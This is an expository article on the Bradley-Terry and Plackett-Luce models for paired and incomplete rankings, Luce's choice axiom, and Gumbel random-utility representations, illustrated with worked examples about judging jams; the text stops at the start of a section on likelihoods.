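# Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry models for partial and incomplete rankings, and the role of Luce's choice axiom

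## How do the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models turn worths into rankings?

The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce statistical models give each item a positive number, its worth, and use the worths to calculate the probability of any particular result. The Bradley-Terry model covers comparisons of two items, while the Plackett-Luce model covers rankings of any length and gives the same probabilities as Bradley-Terry when a ranking has only two items. Statisticians have applied the two models to chess tournaments, taste tests, elections and motor races. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also includes among the applications the ranking of large language models from people's choices between two answers.

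The models are appealing largely because they can handle incomplete rankings. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives the example of judges at a fair who might each see and rank only a few of the entries. Suppose the entries are jams, and one judge ranks three, another five, and a third only two. Averaging the places doesn't work, because second out of two is last while second out of five is fairly good, and some judges may have tasted better jams than others. If each jam has a worth, the models can use the same set of worths to calculate the probability of each judge's ranking.

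Suppose four entries, A, B, C and D, have worths 4, 3, 2 and 1. In practice the analyst has to estimate the worths from the rankings, but estimation depends on calculating the probability of a ranking from known worths.

### Kinds of ranking data

Judges can report their preferences in several forms, and some forms reveal more than others about the entries left out of the order.

| Kind of data | What the judge reports | Example | What stays open |
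|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | The better of two items | B over C | Everything about A and D |
| Groupwise choice | The single best of three or more items | A, out of A, B and D | B against D; everything about C |
| Subset ranking | A full order of some items, with no comparison of the others | A, then C, then D | Where B belongs |
| Top-n ranking | An order of the best n items, all others being below them | A, then B, out of all four | C against D |
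| Complete ranking | An order of all the items, without ties | A, B, C, D | Nothing |

The term "partial ranking" is ambiguous because authors use it for both subset rankings and top-n rankings. A judge's sheet that reads "A, C" could be either. If the judge tasted only A and C, the sheet records one comparison. If the judge tasted all four jams and named the best two, it also records that A and C both beat B and D. Guiver and Snelson (2009), in *Bayesian inference for Plackett-Luce ranking models*, give everyday examples of both. A season of motor races with a different field of drivers each time yields subset rankings. People listing their ten favourite films, or search engines returning their ten best documents, yield top-10 rankings.

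A paired comparison is a subset ranking of length two, and a groupwise choice is a top-1 ranking of the group the judge saw. These forms can also be combined, as when a judge tastes three of the four jams and names only the winner. Neither basic model allows ties, although Hunter describes extensions of Bradley-Terry that do.

### Two items: the Bradley-Terry formula

Write w(i) for the worth of item i. The Bradley-Terry model sets

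P(i beats j) = w(i) / (w(i) + w(j)).

With the worths above, A beats B with probability 4/7 and beats D with probability 4/5. The odds of a win (the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing) equal the ratio of the worths, so they are 4 to 3 for A against B and 4 to 1 for A against D.

The probabilities depend only on the ratios of the worths. Multiplying all four worths by ten leaves the probability that A beats B at 40/(40 + 30) = 4/7, because the common factor cancels. Worths therefore don't measure absolute quality, and a set of superb jams could have the same worths as a set of barely edible ones. To get unique values, analysts fix the scale by convention. Hunter makes the worths sum to one, so the four here become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

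Many authors prefer to work with the logarithm of the worth, the log-worth, which Fang and colleagues call the utility. Writing u(i) for the log-worth of i, the same formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(i) − u(j)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic curve, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two log-worths are equal. The log-worths of A, B, C and D are about 1.386, 1.099, 0.693 and 0. Taking logs turns ratios of worths into differences, so adding the same constant to all four log-worths leaves the probabilities unchanged. A's log-worth exceeds C's by 0.693, and C's exceeds D's by the same amount, so A beats C as often as C beats D, two times in three. Log-worths can be any real number, and using them makes the model a logistic regression, which standard statistical software can fit.

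The formula restricts which win probabilities are possible. Four items make six pairs, and without a model each pair could have its own win probability. The worths supply only three free numbers, since one of the four just sets the scale, so the six probabilities cannot all vary independently. They are linked by multiplication of odds. The odds of A over B are 4/3, those of B over C are 3/2, and their product, 2, gives the odds of A over C. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) credit the statistician I. J. Good with the argument that this rule alone, applied to every three items, leads to the Bradley-Terry formula.

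This restriction lets the model predict comparisons that nobody has made. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) works through a taste test of four variants of one product, with 372 comparisons in all. The third and fourth variants were never compared with each other, so their estimated worths, 0.2294 and 0.1431, come from how each fared against the first two. The formula gives a probability of about 62 per cent that the third would beat the fourth. Since no direct comparison supports this figure, its accuracy depends on whether the multiplication rule holds.

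More than one person invented the formula. Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, proposed it to measure the strength of chess players. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, which dates the paper a year earlier than most authors do, Zermelo was mainly concerned with tournaments in which some pairs of players meet more often than others, where a simple count of wins can be unfair. Zermelo asserted the formula without deriving it. He applied the method to the New York Masters' Tournament of 1924, scaling the strengths to sum to 100.

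The field then saw little work for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952. Bradley recalls that his interest came from sensory testing, where tasters judge more easily if they face only a few samples at a time and their palates do not tire. He calls the parameters measures of "worth". Glickman notes that the prominent researchers of the 1950s did not cite Zermelo and may not have known of his paper. Lester Ford independently proposed the model in 1957. Arpad Elo's chess rating system, used in tournaments since the 1960s, is based on the same formula.

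### Longer rankings: choosing again and again

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the approach from pairs to larger groups. He assumed that the odds between two items do not depend on which other items are present. This assumption is now called Luce's choice axiom, and it implies that the probability of choosing an item from any choice set (the items available at that moment) is its worth divided by the total worth of the set. A judge therefore picks A from all four jams with probability 4/10, and picks B from B, C and D with probability 3/6.

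A ranking then arises as a series of such choices without replacement. Take the order A, B, C, D:

1. All four entries are available, with a total worth of 10. The judge picks A with probability 4/10.
2. B, C and D remain, with a total of 6. The judge picks B with probability 3/6.
3. C and D remain, with a total of 3. The judge picks C with probability 2/3.
4. D is left over and takes last place with probability 1.

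Multiplying gives 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 2/15, or about 13 per cent. In general, the Plackett-Luce probability of the order 1, 2, …, k is the product

w(1)/(w(1) + w(2) + … + w(k)) × w(2)/(w(2) + … + w(k)) × … × w(k−1)/(w(k−1) + w(k)).

Each factor in the Plackett-Luce product is the worth of the item in one place divided by the total worth of that item and all those ranked below it. When k = 2, the only remaining factor is the Bradley-Terry formula.

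Of the 24 ways to order four items, A, B, C, D is the most probable, with probability 2/15. The reverse order, D, C, B, A, is the least probable, at 1/10 × 2/9 × 3/7 = 1/105, which is fourteen times smaller. *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Kim, 2023) proves that swapping two neighbours so that the one with the lower worth comes first always makes an order less probable. For example, swapping C and D in the most probable order halves its probability to 1/15. Under this model, judges will often disagree when the worths are this close, so a judge who ranks C above B has not made an error.

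Adding up the right orders gives each entry's chance of finishing in each place:

| Entry (worth) | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4) | 40.0% | 31.6% | 20.6% | 7.8% |
| B (3) | 30.0% | 30.8% | 26.2% | 13.0% |
| C (2) | 20.0% | 24.1% | 31.7% | 24.1% |
| D (1) | 10.0% | 13.5% | 21.4% | 55.1% |

The first column repeats the worths as shares of their total. Scaling the worths to sum to one is convenient because each worth is then the probability that the item comes first in a complete ranking. The other columns take more calculation. For A to finish second, another item must come first and A must then come first among the rest, which has probability 3/10 × 4/7 + 2/10 × 4/8 + 1/10 × 4/9, or 31.6 per cent.

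Poker players make exactly this calculation. Chatterjee and colleagues report that leading tournament players treat the money in front of each finalist as that player's worth, compute the probabilities of the finishing orders, and use them to split the prize money. Nobody has to estimate anything, because the worths are lying on the table. (Whether the order of elimination really follows the formula is another matter, and the same paper points to work that disputes it.)

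Chatterjee and colleagues describe the Plackett-Luce model as drawing balls of different weights from an urn, one at a time and without replacement, with probabilities proportional to weight. Guiver and Snelson use a vase, an image they credit to Silverberg, that holds an unlimited number of coloured balls in proportion to the worths. Someone keeps drawing balls, ignoring any colour that has already come up, and the order in which new colours appear is the ranking. The proportions in the vase stay the same after each draw, so the second factor, the probability that B comes second given that A came first, is the original probability of B among the draws that are not A. This is 0.3/0.6, which equals 3/6.

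The Plackett-Luce model is named after Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett, and Hunter credits the name to a 1995 book by John Marden. Plackett's *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975) defined a probability distribution over all the orders of r objects and applied it to election votes, among other data. His full scheme allowed up to r! − 1 parameters, enough to give every order its own probability. For four objects that is 23 parameters, while the worth model needs only three. Pendergrass and Bradley had already published the worth model's formula for groups of three in 1960.

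### Internal consistency

Suppose one judge tastes only jams A and B, while another ranks all four jams and so also puts A and B in order. To combine both rankings in one analysis, the probability that A ranks above B has to be the same in both cases. Hunter calls this property internal consistency, which means that the probability of an order among some items does not depend on the larger set in which they were ranked.

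For three items the proof takes a few lines. Let the items be i, j and k, with worths a, b and c. Item i ends up above item j in three of the six possible orders:

- i, j, k has probability a/(a + b + c) × b/(b + c);
- i, k, j has probability a/(a + b + c) × c/(b + c);
- k, i, j has probability c/(a + b + c) × a/(a + b).

In the first two orders i comes first, and since b/(b + c) and c/(b + c) add up to one, these orders together contribute a/(a + b + c). Adding the third gives

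a/(a + b + c) × (1 + c/(a + b)) = a/(a + b + c) × (a + b + c)/(a + b) = a/(a + b).

The worth of k has dropped out, and what remains is the Bradley-Terry probability that i beats j.

Hunter proves the general case the same way. For a ranking of k items, he adds up the probabilities of the k orders that differ only in the position of one chosen item, and shows that the sum equals the Plackett-Luce formula for the other k − 1. Repeating this step removes any number of items.

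The running example confirms the result by brute force. A stands above B in twelve of the 24 orders:

| In first place | Orders with A above B | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | All six that begin with A | 4/10 = 14/35 |
| B | None | 0 |
| C | C A B D (3/40), C A D B (1/40), C D A B (1/70) | 4/35 |
| D | D A B C (2/75), D A C B (4/225), D C A B (4/315) | 2/35 |

The sum is 20/35, or 4/7, which equals the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B. The rows also show why the two values match. If A or B comes first, that decides which of them ranks higher, and the odds are 4 to 3 in favor of A. If C or D comes first, A and B both remain for the next round, where the odds between them are still 4 to 3.

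Not all sensible ranking models behave like this. Imagine a judge who compares A, B and C two at a time, following the Bradley-Terry formula for each pair, and who starts over whenever the three results form a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), until they give a proper ranking. Multiplying the pair probabilities and excluding the circles gives a probability of 96/162, about 59 per cent, that A ranks above B. The same judge comparing only A and B would favour A 57 per cent of the time, so the presence of C changes the relation between the other two. An analyst using this model would have to know which jams were on the table to interpret the order of A and B.

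*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) notes that under Plackett-Luce it makes no difference whether an assessor ranked only the subset or ranked everything and then thinned the list. But it does matter how the dropped items were chosen. The calculation above fixes the pair A and B before looking at their order, so "A, then B" has probability 4/7. If a judge instead ranks all four jams and strikes out the last two, the ranking itself determines which two remain, and "A, then B" has the probability of a top-2 ranking, 4/10 × 3/6 = 1/5.

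### Ringing clocks and noisy scores

Repeated choice from the top is one way to produce Plackett-Luce rankings. Two other methods give the same probabilities and make some properties of the model easier to see.

In the first, each entry has a clock that rings once, after an exponentially distributed waiting time, so a clock with rate r is still silent after t hours with probability e^(−rt). The clocks run independently, and each clock's rate equals its entry's worth, so the clocks of A, B, C and D ring after 15, 20, 30 and 60 minutes on average. The entries are ranked in the order in which their clocks ring.

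A's clock rings first with probability 4/10, the first factor of the Plackett-Luce formula. The probability density for A's clock ringing at time t is 4e^(−4t), and the other three clocks are all still silent at that time with probability e^(−3t) × e^(−2t) × e^(−t). Multiplying these gives 4e^(−10t), which integrates to 4/10 over all t. This product also equals 4/10 times 10e^(−10t), and 10e^(−10t) is the density of the first ring, whichever clock it comes from. So A has a 4/10 chance of being first whether the first ring comes early or late.

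The second factor depends on memorylessness, a property unique to exponential waiting times. If a clock with rate r has been silent for s hours, the probability that it stays silent for another t hours is e^(−r(s+t)) divided by e^(−rs), which is e^(−rt), the same as for a clock that has just started. So when A's clock rings, the clocks of B, C and D, with rates 3, 2 and 1, behave as if they had just started. B's clock rings next with probability 3/6, and C's then rings before D's with probability 2/3, so the product is 2/15 as before. With other kinds of clock, such as ones that become more likely to ring the longer they have waited, the elapsed time would generally change the odds among those still silent, and the simple product would no longer give the ranking's probability.

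Chatterjee and colleagues prove the formula directly by integrating over all the ringing times that produce a given order, beginning with the last clock. For A, B, C, D, the successive integrations introduce the divisors 1, 3, 6 and 10, and the four densities contribute a numerator of 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The result is 24/180, or 2/15, as before.

Removing D's clock does not change when the other three ring, so the order of A, B and C keeps its probabilities and the model is internally consistent. This argument does not use the exponential distribution, so any model that gives each item an independent random time or score and sorts by it is also internally consistent. With exponential clocks, each shorter ranking also follows the Plackett-Luce formula, with the worths unchanged. Hunter shows that Luce's axiom implies internal consistency; the converse does not hold.

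The last picture uses scores instead of times. Each entry's score is its log-worth plus an independent random disturbance, and the highest score takes first place. Economists and psychologists call this a random utility model. The disturbance has to follow the Gumbel distribution, also known as the double exponential, which gives a value of at most x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). It has a standard deviation of about 1.28 and a longer upper tail than lower tail. A's log-worth exceeds D's by 1.39, slightly more than one standard deviation of the disturbance, so D still finishes ahead one time in five.

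The negative logarithm of a clock's ringing time is a score. A clock with rate w rings at time Y/w, where Y is the waiting time of a clock with rate 1, so its score is ln w − ln Y. The first term is the log-worth. The second, −ln Y, has a Gumbel distribution, because it is at most x exactly when Y is at least e^(−x), which happens with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Earlier rings correspond to higher scores, so the two procedures always produce the same order. Recent authors tend to credit this result to Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, but Yellott attributes it to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley, whose theorem Luce and Patrick Suppes had reported in 1965.

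A judge might rank jams by picking the best, then the best of the rest, and so on, or by giving every jam a noisy score and sorting the scores. These two methods can produce rankings with identical probabilities, so a good fit of the Plackett-Luce model doesn't show which one the judges used.

The scores also connect the model to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 proposal that people compare things by noisy inner impressions, with normally distributed noise. Normal and Gumbel noise are almost impossible to tell apart from paired comparisons, and Yellott mentions a table in Luce's 1959 book in which their predictions are virtually identical. At least one other noise distribution gives exactly the same probabilities for pairs as Gumbel noise. In a construction by Hamilton and colleagues, each item draws an exponential value whose mean, not its rate, equals its worth, and the larger value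 wins. Taking logarithms gives the Gumbel model with the sign of the noise reversed. The noise affects a pair only through the difference between the two noise terms, and that difference has the same distribution with either sign, so A still beats B with probability 4/7.

With three items, the two versions give different probabilities. Under the upside-down Gumbel noise, A has the highest value among A, B and C with probability 128/273, about 46.9 per cent, whereas Plackett-Luce gives 4/9, or 44.4 per cent. Yellott proved that, among models that add independent noise from the same distribution to a fixed value for each item, only those with Gumbel noise reproduce Luce's choice probabilities for both pairs and triples.

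## What does Luce's choice axiom say, and how much of the model follows from it?

Luce stated his axiom only in terms of choice probabilities, which an experimenter could in principle measure, and proved from it that the worths exist.

Suppose a judge choosing among all four jams picks A 40 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time, so the odds between them are 4 to 3. If the organisers take C and D off the table, the two probabilities rise to about 57 and 43 per cent, but under the axiom the odds stay at 4 to 3. Write P(i | S) for the probability that the judge chooses item i from the choice set S. The constant-odds form of the axiom is then

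P(i | S) / P(j | S) = P(i | {i, j}) / P(j | {i, j})

for every choice set S that contains both items.

Luce also stated the axiom as a product. Let R be any group of items within S that includes i, and let P(R | S) be the probability that the judge's choice from S falls somewhere in R. Then

P(i | S) = P(i | R) × P(R | S).

With the four jams, a judge picks one of A, B and D with probability 8/10, and picks A with probability 4/8 when offered only those three. The product, 4/10, is the probability of picking A from all four. The judge doesn't have to narrow the field before deciding, although the calculation can be read that way. The equation has to hold for every possible group, so using the group of A and B alone must also give 4/10, and it does (7/10 × 4/7).

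Each form implies the other. If the product form holds for both i and j, dividing one equation by the other cancels P(R | S) and leaves equal odds in S and R. Conversely, if the odds are constant, the probabilities within R keep the proportions they had in S. Since they must add up to one, each equals the option's probability in S divided by P(R | S). Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues prove in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2021) that the two forms remain equivalent even when some probabilities are zero.

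### From constant odds to worths

The proof by de Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, is short:

1. Define the worth w(i) of each item as the probability that a judge chooses it from the full set.
2. Take any smaller choice set S. By constant odds, P(j | S) = P(i | S) × w(j)/w(i) for every j in S.
3. Add up both sides over all the items in S. The left side is 1, and the right side is P(i | S) times the total worth of S, divided by w(i).

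Rearranging gives P(i | S) = w(i) / (total worth of S), the formula behind both Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce. Conversely, any choice probabilities of this form satisfy the axiom, because the total cancels from the odds. The worths are unique up to a common multiplier.

So a worth summarises how often people choose an item, and the proof requires no assumptions about pleasure, quality or anything else in the judge's mind.

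The axiom is a strong restriction. Four items form eleven choice sets of two or more items: six pairs, four triples and the full set. Without the axiom, each pair has one free probability, each triple has two and the full set has three, for a total of 17. The axiom lets three numbers determine all 17.

The proof divides by probabilities, so every item must have some chance of winning against every other. Suppose two of the jams at the fair are mouldy and nobody ever picks one when an edible jam is available. If both had a worth of zero, the probability of choosing one over the other would be 0/0. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that, in such cases, the product form of the axiom implies a choice in two stages. A deterministic preference first removes every item that some available item always beats, and worths then govern the choice among the rest. The two mouldy jams can therefore have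 positive worths, which matter only when no edible jam is available.

### Arrow's condition of the same name

Economists often call the constant-odds property "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA). It is easy to confuse with a condition of the same name in the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting.

Arrow's condition concerns procedures that combine several people's rankings into one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, it compares two situations with the same people and alternatives but different preferences. If each person ranks A and B the same way in both situations, the group must too.

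Suppose three judges rank jams A, B and C, and the fair awards two points for a first place and one for a second. Two judges report A, B, C and the third reports B, C, A, so A and B tie on four points. If the third judge instead reports B, A, C, then A wins by five points to four, although no judge has changed their mind about A against B. The scoring system therefore violates Arrow's condition, which concerns changes in opinion about a fixed set of items. Luce's axiom doesn't apply to this example because it concerns what happens when items are added or removed while the chooser's tendencies stay fixed, and all three jams were available throughout.

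In 1977 Luce described his axiom as a "natural probabilistic formulation" of Arrow's principle and valued it as a "canon of probabilistic rationality". Paramesh Ray had written in 1973 that Luce's condition belonged to an entirely different category. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues largely resolve the disagreement by pointing to a consistency condition that Arrow stated for a single chooser in 1948 and 1959. It says that if someone picks A from a large set, removing some of the rejected items should not change the choice. Their theorem splits Luce's axiom into two parts: the items with any chance of being chosen must satisfy Arrow's consistency condition, and the probabilities among them must follow the ordinary rule for conditional probability. Luce's remark is therefore fair if it refers to this consistency condition, but misleading if readers take it to refer to the condition in Arrow's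 voting theorem.

### What paired comparisons can and cannot show

The axiom places no restriction on choice probabilities when it is applied only to pairs. The only smaller groups inside a pair are single items, and a judge offered one jam picks it with certainty, so the product form reduces to P(i | {i, j}) = 1 × P(i | {i, j}). But the Bradley-Terry model does restrict pairs, because it requires the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C to equal the odds of A over C (4/3 × 3/2 = 2).

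The restriction comes from applying the axiom to all three options together. Within any one choice set, odds are ratios of shares of the same total, so the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C. Under the axiom, these odds stay the same when each pair is offered alone, so an experimenter who only ever shows pairs can still check the result. Suppose the pairwise odds are 4/3 for A over B, 3/2 for B over C and 5 for A over C. The first two multiply to 2, not 5, so no choice probabilities for A, B and C together could match all three, and the axiom must be false for at least one pair.

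The same rule can be stated without odds. Circles of results, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, will occur by chance, but they should be equally common in both directions. The probability of this circle is 4/7 × 3/5 × 2/6, or 4/35. The probability of the opposite circle is 3/7 × 2/5 × 4/6, which is also 4/35.

A model can pass this test and still violate the axiom. The upside-down Gumbel model of the previous section agrees with Bradley-Terry on every pair, so its odds multiply exactly. But its odds of A over C are 2 when only those two are offered and 2.4 when B is offered as well. No amount of paired data could reveal this change, because paired experiments never offer all three options at once.

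Failures of the multiplication rule can also be hard to detect in paired data. Yellott compares Luce's rule for combining pairs with the rule from Thurstone's model with normal noise. If A beats B with probability 4/7 and B beats C with probability 3/5, Luce's rule predicts that A beats C 66.7 per cent of the time, and Thurstone's predicts 66.8. The gap grows for lopsided pairs, but it is still small when the odds are 4 to 1 in both comparisons, where the predictions are 94.1 and 95.4 per cent.

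Many experiments mix pairs with larger groups, and neither the axiom nor the pair rule may apply directly to such data. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) gives an example with four items, where the data cover one triple, {A, B, C}, and the pairs that match each of its items with D. The axiom does not apply directly because there are no data on smaller sets inside the triple, and the pair rule does not apply because the pairs form no circle. The assumption that the items have worths can still be tested. If A has odds of 4 to 1 against D and B has odds of 3 to 1, judges choosing from the triple should favour A over B by 4 to 3. If they pick B more often than A, no worths can fit.

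The general condition is that, for any chain of overlapping choice sets that returns to its starting item, multiplying the choice probabilities around the chain gives the same product in both directions. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that worths can reproduce a set of choice probabilities if and only if this condition holds. In their example, dropping the triple leaves only the comparisons with D. These contain no chain that could contradict the model, so any win probabilities would fit it.

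### From choices to rankings

Everything so far concerns single choices. To cover rankings, the Plackett-Luce model also assumes that the judge chooses the best item, then the best of those left, and so on, with each choice independent of the earlier ones and the worths unchanged throughout. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen call this Luce's Ranking Postulate in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking* (2020).

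Authors often don't separate Luce's axiom from the assumption that a ranking is a sequence of independent choices. Fang and colleagues call the axiom the defining property of the Plackett-Luce model. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018), which introduces a software package for fitting the model, observes that a ranking can be viewed as a sequence of independent choices and then presents the formula as a consequence of Luce's axiom. Much of the derivation depends on that view of rankings, not on the axiom alone.

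*Generalized Thurstone models for ranking* (Yellott, 1980) shows that, for three items, the ranking assumption follows if judges are consistent. This means that on each occasion a judge has a complete order in mind, possibly a different one each time, and picks whichever available item is highest in it. B is above C in the orders that begin with B and in the order A, B, C. The probability of A, B, C is therefore the probability that B beats C minus the probability that B is best of the three, or 3/5 − 3/9 = 4/15. This equals the Plackett-Luce value, 4/9 × 3/5.

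With four items the argument breaks down. Yellott gives two different distributions over the 24 orders that lead to identical choices from every set, using items of equal worth. The same device works for the running example. Start with the Plackett-Luce probabilities and shift two percentage points between four of the orders:

| Order | Plackett-Luce | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 13.3% | 15.3% |
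| A, B, D, C | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| B, A, C, D | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| B, A, D, C | 5.7% | 7.7% |
| The other 20 orders together | 62.9% | 62.9% |

The changes cancel across the top two rows, where A stands above B, and across the first and third rows, where C stands above D. All four orders agree on every other comparison. So the judge's choices from all eleven choice sets keep the same probabilities and still satisfy Luce's axiom, but the rankings no longer follow Plackett-Luce. In the altered model, judges who put A above B at the top are more likely than before to put C above D at the bottom, perhaps because A and C are both sweet. An experimenter can detect such a link from complete rankings, but not from single choices, however many are collected.

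Conversely, people might rank by repeated choice without obeying Luce's axiom. In *Choosing to Rank*, Ragain and Ugander (2018) treat the rule for single choices and the method of turning choices into a ranking as two parts that a modeller can swap independently. One of their examples is the Mallows model, a standard alternative in which an order is less probable the more pairs it reverses relative to a central order. This model also amounts to choosing repeatedly from the top, with an item's chance falling by a constant factor for every available item that precedes it in the central order. If the central order is A, B, C and the factor is one half, the odds of A over C are 4 to 1 when B is present and 2 to 1 when B is absent.

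Bamber and colleagues look for a single premise that would imply both assumptions. Suppose the items are divided into two groups, with A and B in one and C and D in the other. Their premise is that the order of C and D is independent of the event that A and B fill the first two places in a given order, and likewise for every other division. This premise alone yields the Plackett-Luce distribution. Adding the assumption that judges choose by consulting their ranking then yields Luce's axiom. The premise fails in the altered model above, where C beats D about 67% of the time overall but 76.5% of the time when A comes first and B second. The ranking model thus requires that the way a judge fills the top places carry no information about how the same judge orders the rest, and only evidence can show whether this is true of people's rankings.

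### Why Gumbel noise, and the coffee, tea and milk example

Sorting items by noisy scores gives the same distribution over rankings as repeated choice when the noise is Gumbel, but generally not when the noise has another distribution, as Ragain and Ugander note.

Noise distributions other than the Gumbel also match Luce's axiom on pairs. Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick proved in 1957 that a noisy-score model matches the axiom on pairs exactly when the difference between two noise terms follows the logistic curve. Gumbel noise has this property, and so does its mirror image. In the 1977 paper, Yellott uses a result by the statistician R. G. Laha to show that there are others with no obvious relation to the Gumbel. He remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on one of them, whose formula fills at least a page.

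Adding triples rules out all these alternatives, by Yellott's theorem from the previous section. The proof works with the differences between noise terms, since only these affect which score is highest. A pair involves one difference, whose distribution can arise from several kinds of noise, but a triple involves two differences that share a term, and their joint distribution identifies the Gumbel. Three items are also enough to identify the normal, the gamma and, as Yellott notes, all the other well-known distributions one would likely consider for such a model. Less familiar distributions can require more items. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* proves that for any number of items n, there are two noise distributions of different types that give the same choice probabilities among n items but different ones among n + 1.

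The theorem's conclusion depends on the noise being independent. If a good mood raises a judge's score for every jam by the same random amount, the scores become correlated and their distribution changes, but their order stays the same. Choices therefore can't establish that the scores are independent Gumbel variables.

Yellott also asks what might lead someone who had never heard of Luce's axiom to assume Gumbel noise. He considers a person choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If there are instead ten identical servings of each and the person may still take only one, it seems reasonable that the chance of taking coffee should stay the same. Yellott calls this "invariance under uniform expansions of the choice set".

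Luce's axiom implies this invariance, because multiplying every drink's total worth by ten leaves the shares unchanged. The invariance alone doesn't imply the axiom. But among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only those with Gumbel noise have the invariance, and they satisfy the axiom.

The reason lies in how the best of several identical cups behaves. Each cup gets its own noise, and the person takes coffee if the highest-scoring coffee beats the highest-scoring tea and the highest-scoring milk. If F(x) is the probability that one noise term is at most x, the largest of k terms is at most x with probability F(x)^k. For Gumbel noise,

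F(x)^k = exp(−k e^(−x)) = exp(−e^(−(x − ln k))),

which is the original distribution moved up by ln k. Every type of drink gains the same amount, so the comparison between them stays as it was.

With normal noise, the largest of ten terms varies less than a single term does. Suppose coffee's fixed value exceeds tea's by half a standard deviation of the noise. The person takes coffee about 64 per cent of the time when offered one cup of each, but about 73 per cent when offered ten of each. If the noise cannot exceed some fixed limit, the effect is more extreme: the chance that the person takes coffee approaches 100 per cent as the number of cups grows.

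How persuasive this is depends on whether it makes sense to give each identical cup a separate random score. Someone who feels like coffee this morning presumably feels that way about all ten cups. The example also multiplies every drink equally, so it doesn't address the harder case where only one option is duplicated, which is the source of the well-known objection about red and blue buses.

### Best first and worst first

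A judge can also build a ranking from the bottom up, removing the worst jam, then the worst of those left. Television contests that vote out one contestant a week produce rankings this way. It seems natural to model this by applying Luce's axiom to the choice of the worst item, using the reciprocals of the items' worths, so that an item with a quarter of another's worth is four times as likely to be removed first.

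Take A, B and D, with worths 4, 3 and 1. Their reciprocals are 1/4, 1/3 and 1, which add up to 19/12. For pairs, the two approaches agree. B is the worse of A and B with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/4) = 4/7, exactly the probability that A is the better. For the order A, D, B they give different answers:

- Best first, the judge picks A from all three with probability 4/8, then D over B with probability 1/4. The product is 1/8, or 0.125.
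- Worst first, the judge removes B from all three with probability (1/3)/(19/12) = 4/19, then removes D rather than A with probability 4/5. The product is 16/95, or about 0.168.

The remaining orders differ as well:

| Order | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 0.375 | 0.361 |
| A, D, B | 0.125 | 0.168 |
| B, A, D | 0.300 | 0.271 |
| B, D, A | 0.075 | 0.118 |
| D, A, B | 0.071 | 0.042 |
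| D, B, A | 0.054 | 0.039 |

The worst-first model does not satisfy Luce's axiom for best choices. Adding up the rows that begin with each item gives a probability of 0.529 that A comes first and 0.082 that D does. The odds of A over D are about 6.5 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 when the judge sees only those two.

Luce proved in 1959 that the conflict is general. Suppose the judge picks the highest-scoring item when asked for the best and the lowest-scoring item when asked for the worst, with the same fixed values and the same distribution of independent noise in both tasks. Then, as Yellott restates the theorem, the best choices and the worst choices cannot both satisfy the axiom unless the judge is equally likely to choose every item. Luce found this before anyone knew about the Gumbel representation, and it looked like an algebraic coincidence. Yellott's uniqueness theorem explains why it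 happens. Picking the lowest score is the same as reversing the sign of every score and picking the highest, which also reverses the sign of the Gumbel noise. The Gumbel distribution is asymmetric, so its mirror image is a different distribution, and with three or more items only the original satisfies the axiom.

The noisy scores turn out to be unnecessary for the result. de Palma and Kilani assume only that there is some probability distribution over complete orders, from which both the best and the worst item follow. For any three items x, y and z,

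P(x is worst) = 1 − P(x beats y) − P(x beats z) + P(x is best).

If best choices follow the worths 4, 3 and 1, the probability that A is worst must be 1 − 4/7 − 4/5 + 4/8, or about 0.129. If worst choices followed the reciprocal worths, it would be 3/19, or about 0.158. The two values are equal only if the square of A's worth equals the product of the other two. For them to be equal for B and D as well, all three worths must be the same.

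Yellott offers a way around this, in which the judge reverses the fixed values but not the noise when asked for the worst item. Best and worst choices would then both satisfy the axiom and would agree on pairs. But the two answers would no longer come from one set of scores, and the rankings would still depend on the direction, as they do in the table.

For three items, a computer search by Yellott found that the probability of an order never differs by more than 0.05 between the two directions. Yellott thought a gap that small was practically impossible to detect in an experiment, which seems too pessimistic for large data sets. With 500 rankings in each direction, the difference for A, D, B would be almost two standard errors, and with several thousand it would be clear. An analyst with that much data should find out whether the judges worked from the top or the bottom before choosing a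 formula.

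## How does each kind of incomplete ranking enter the likelihood?

An analyst estimates the worths using the likelihood, which is the probability of everything the judges reported, as a function of the worths. Worths that make the likelihood larger fit the data better. If the judges work independently, the likelihood is the product of one factor per judge.

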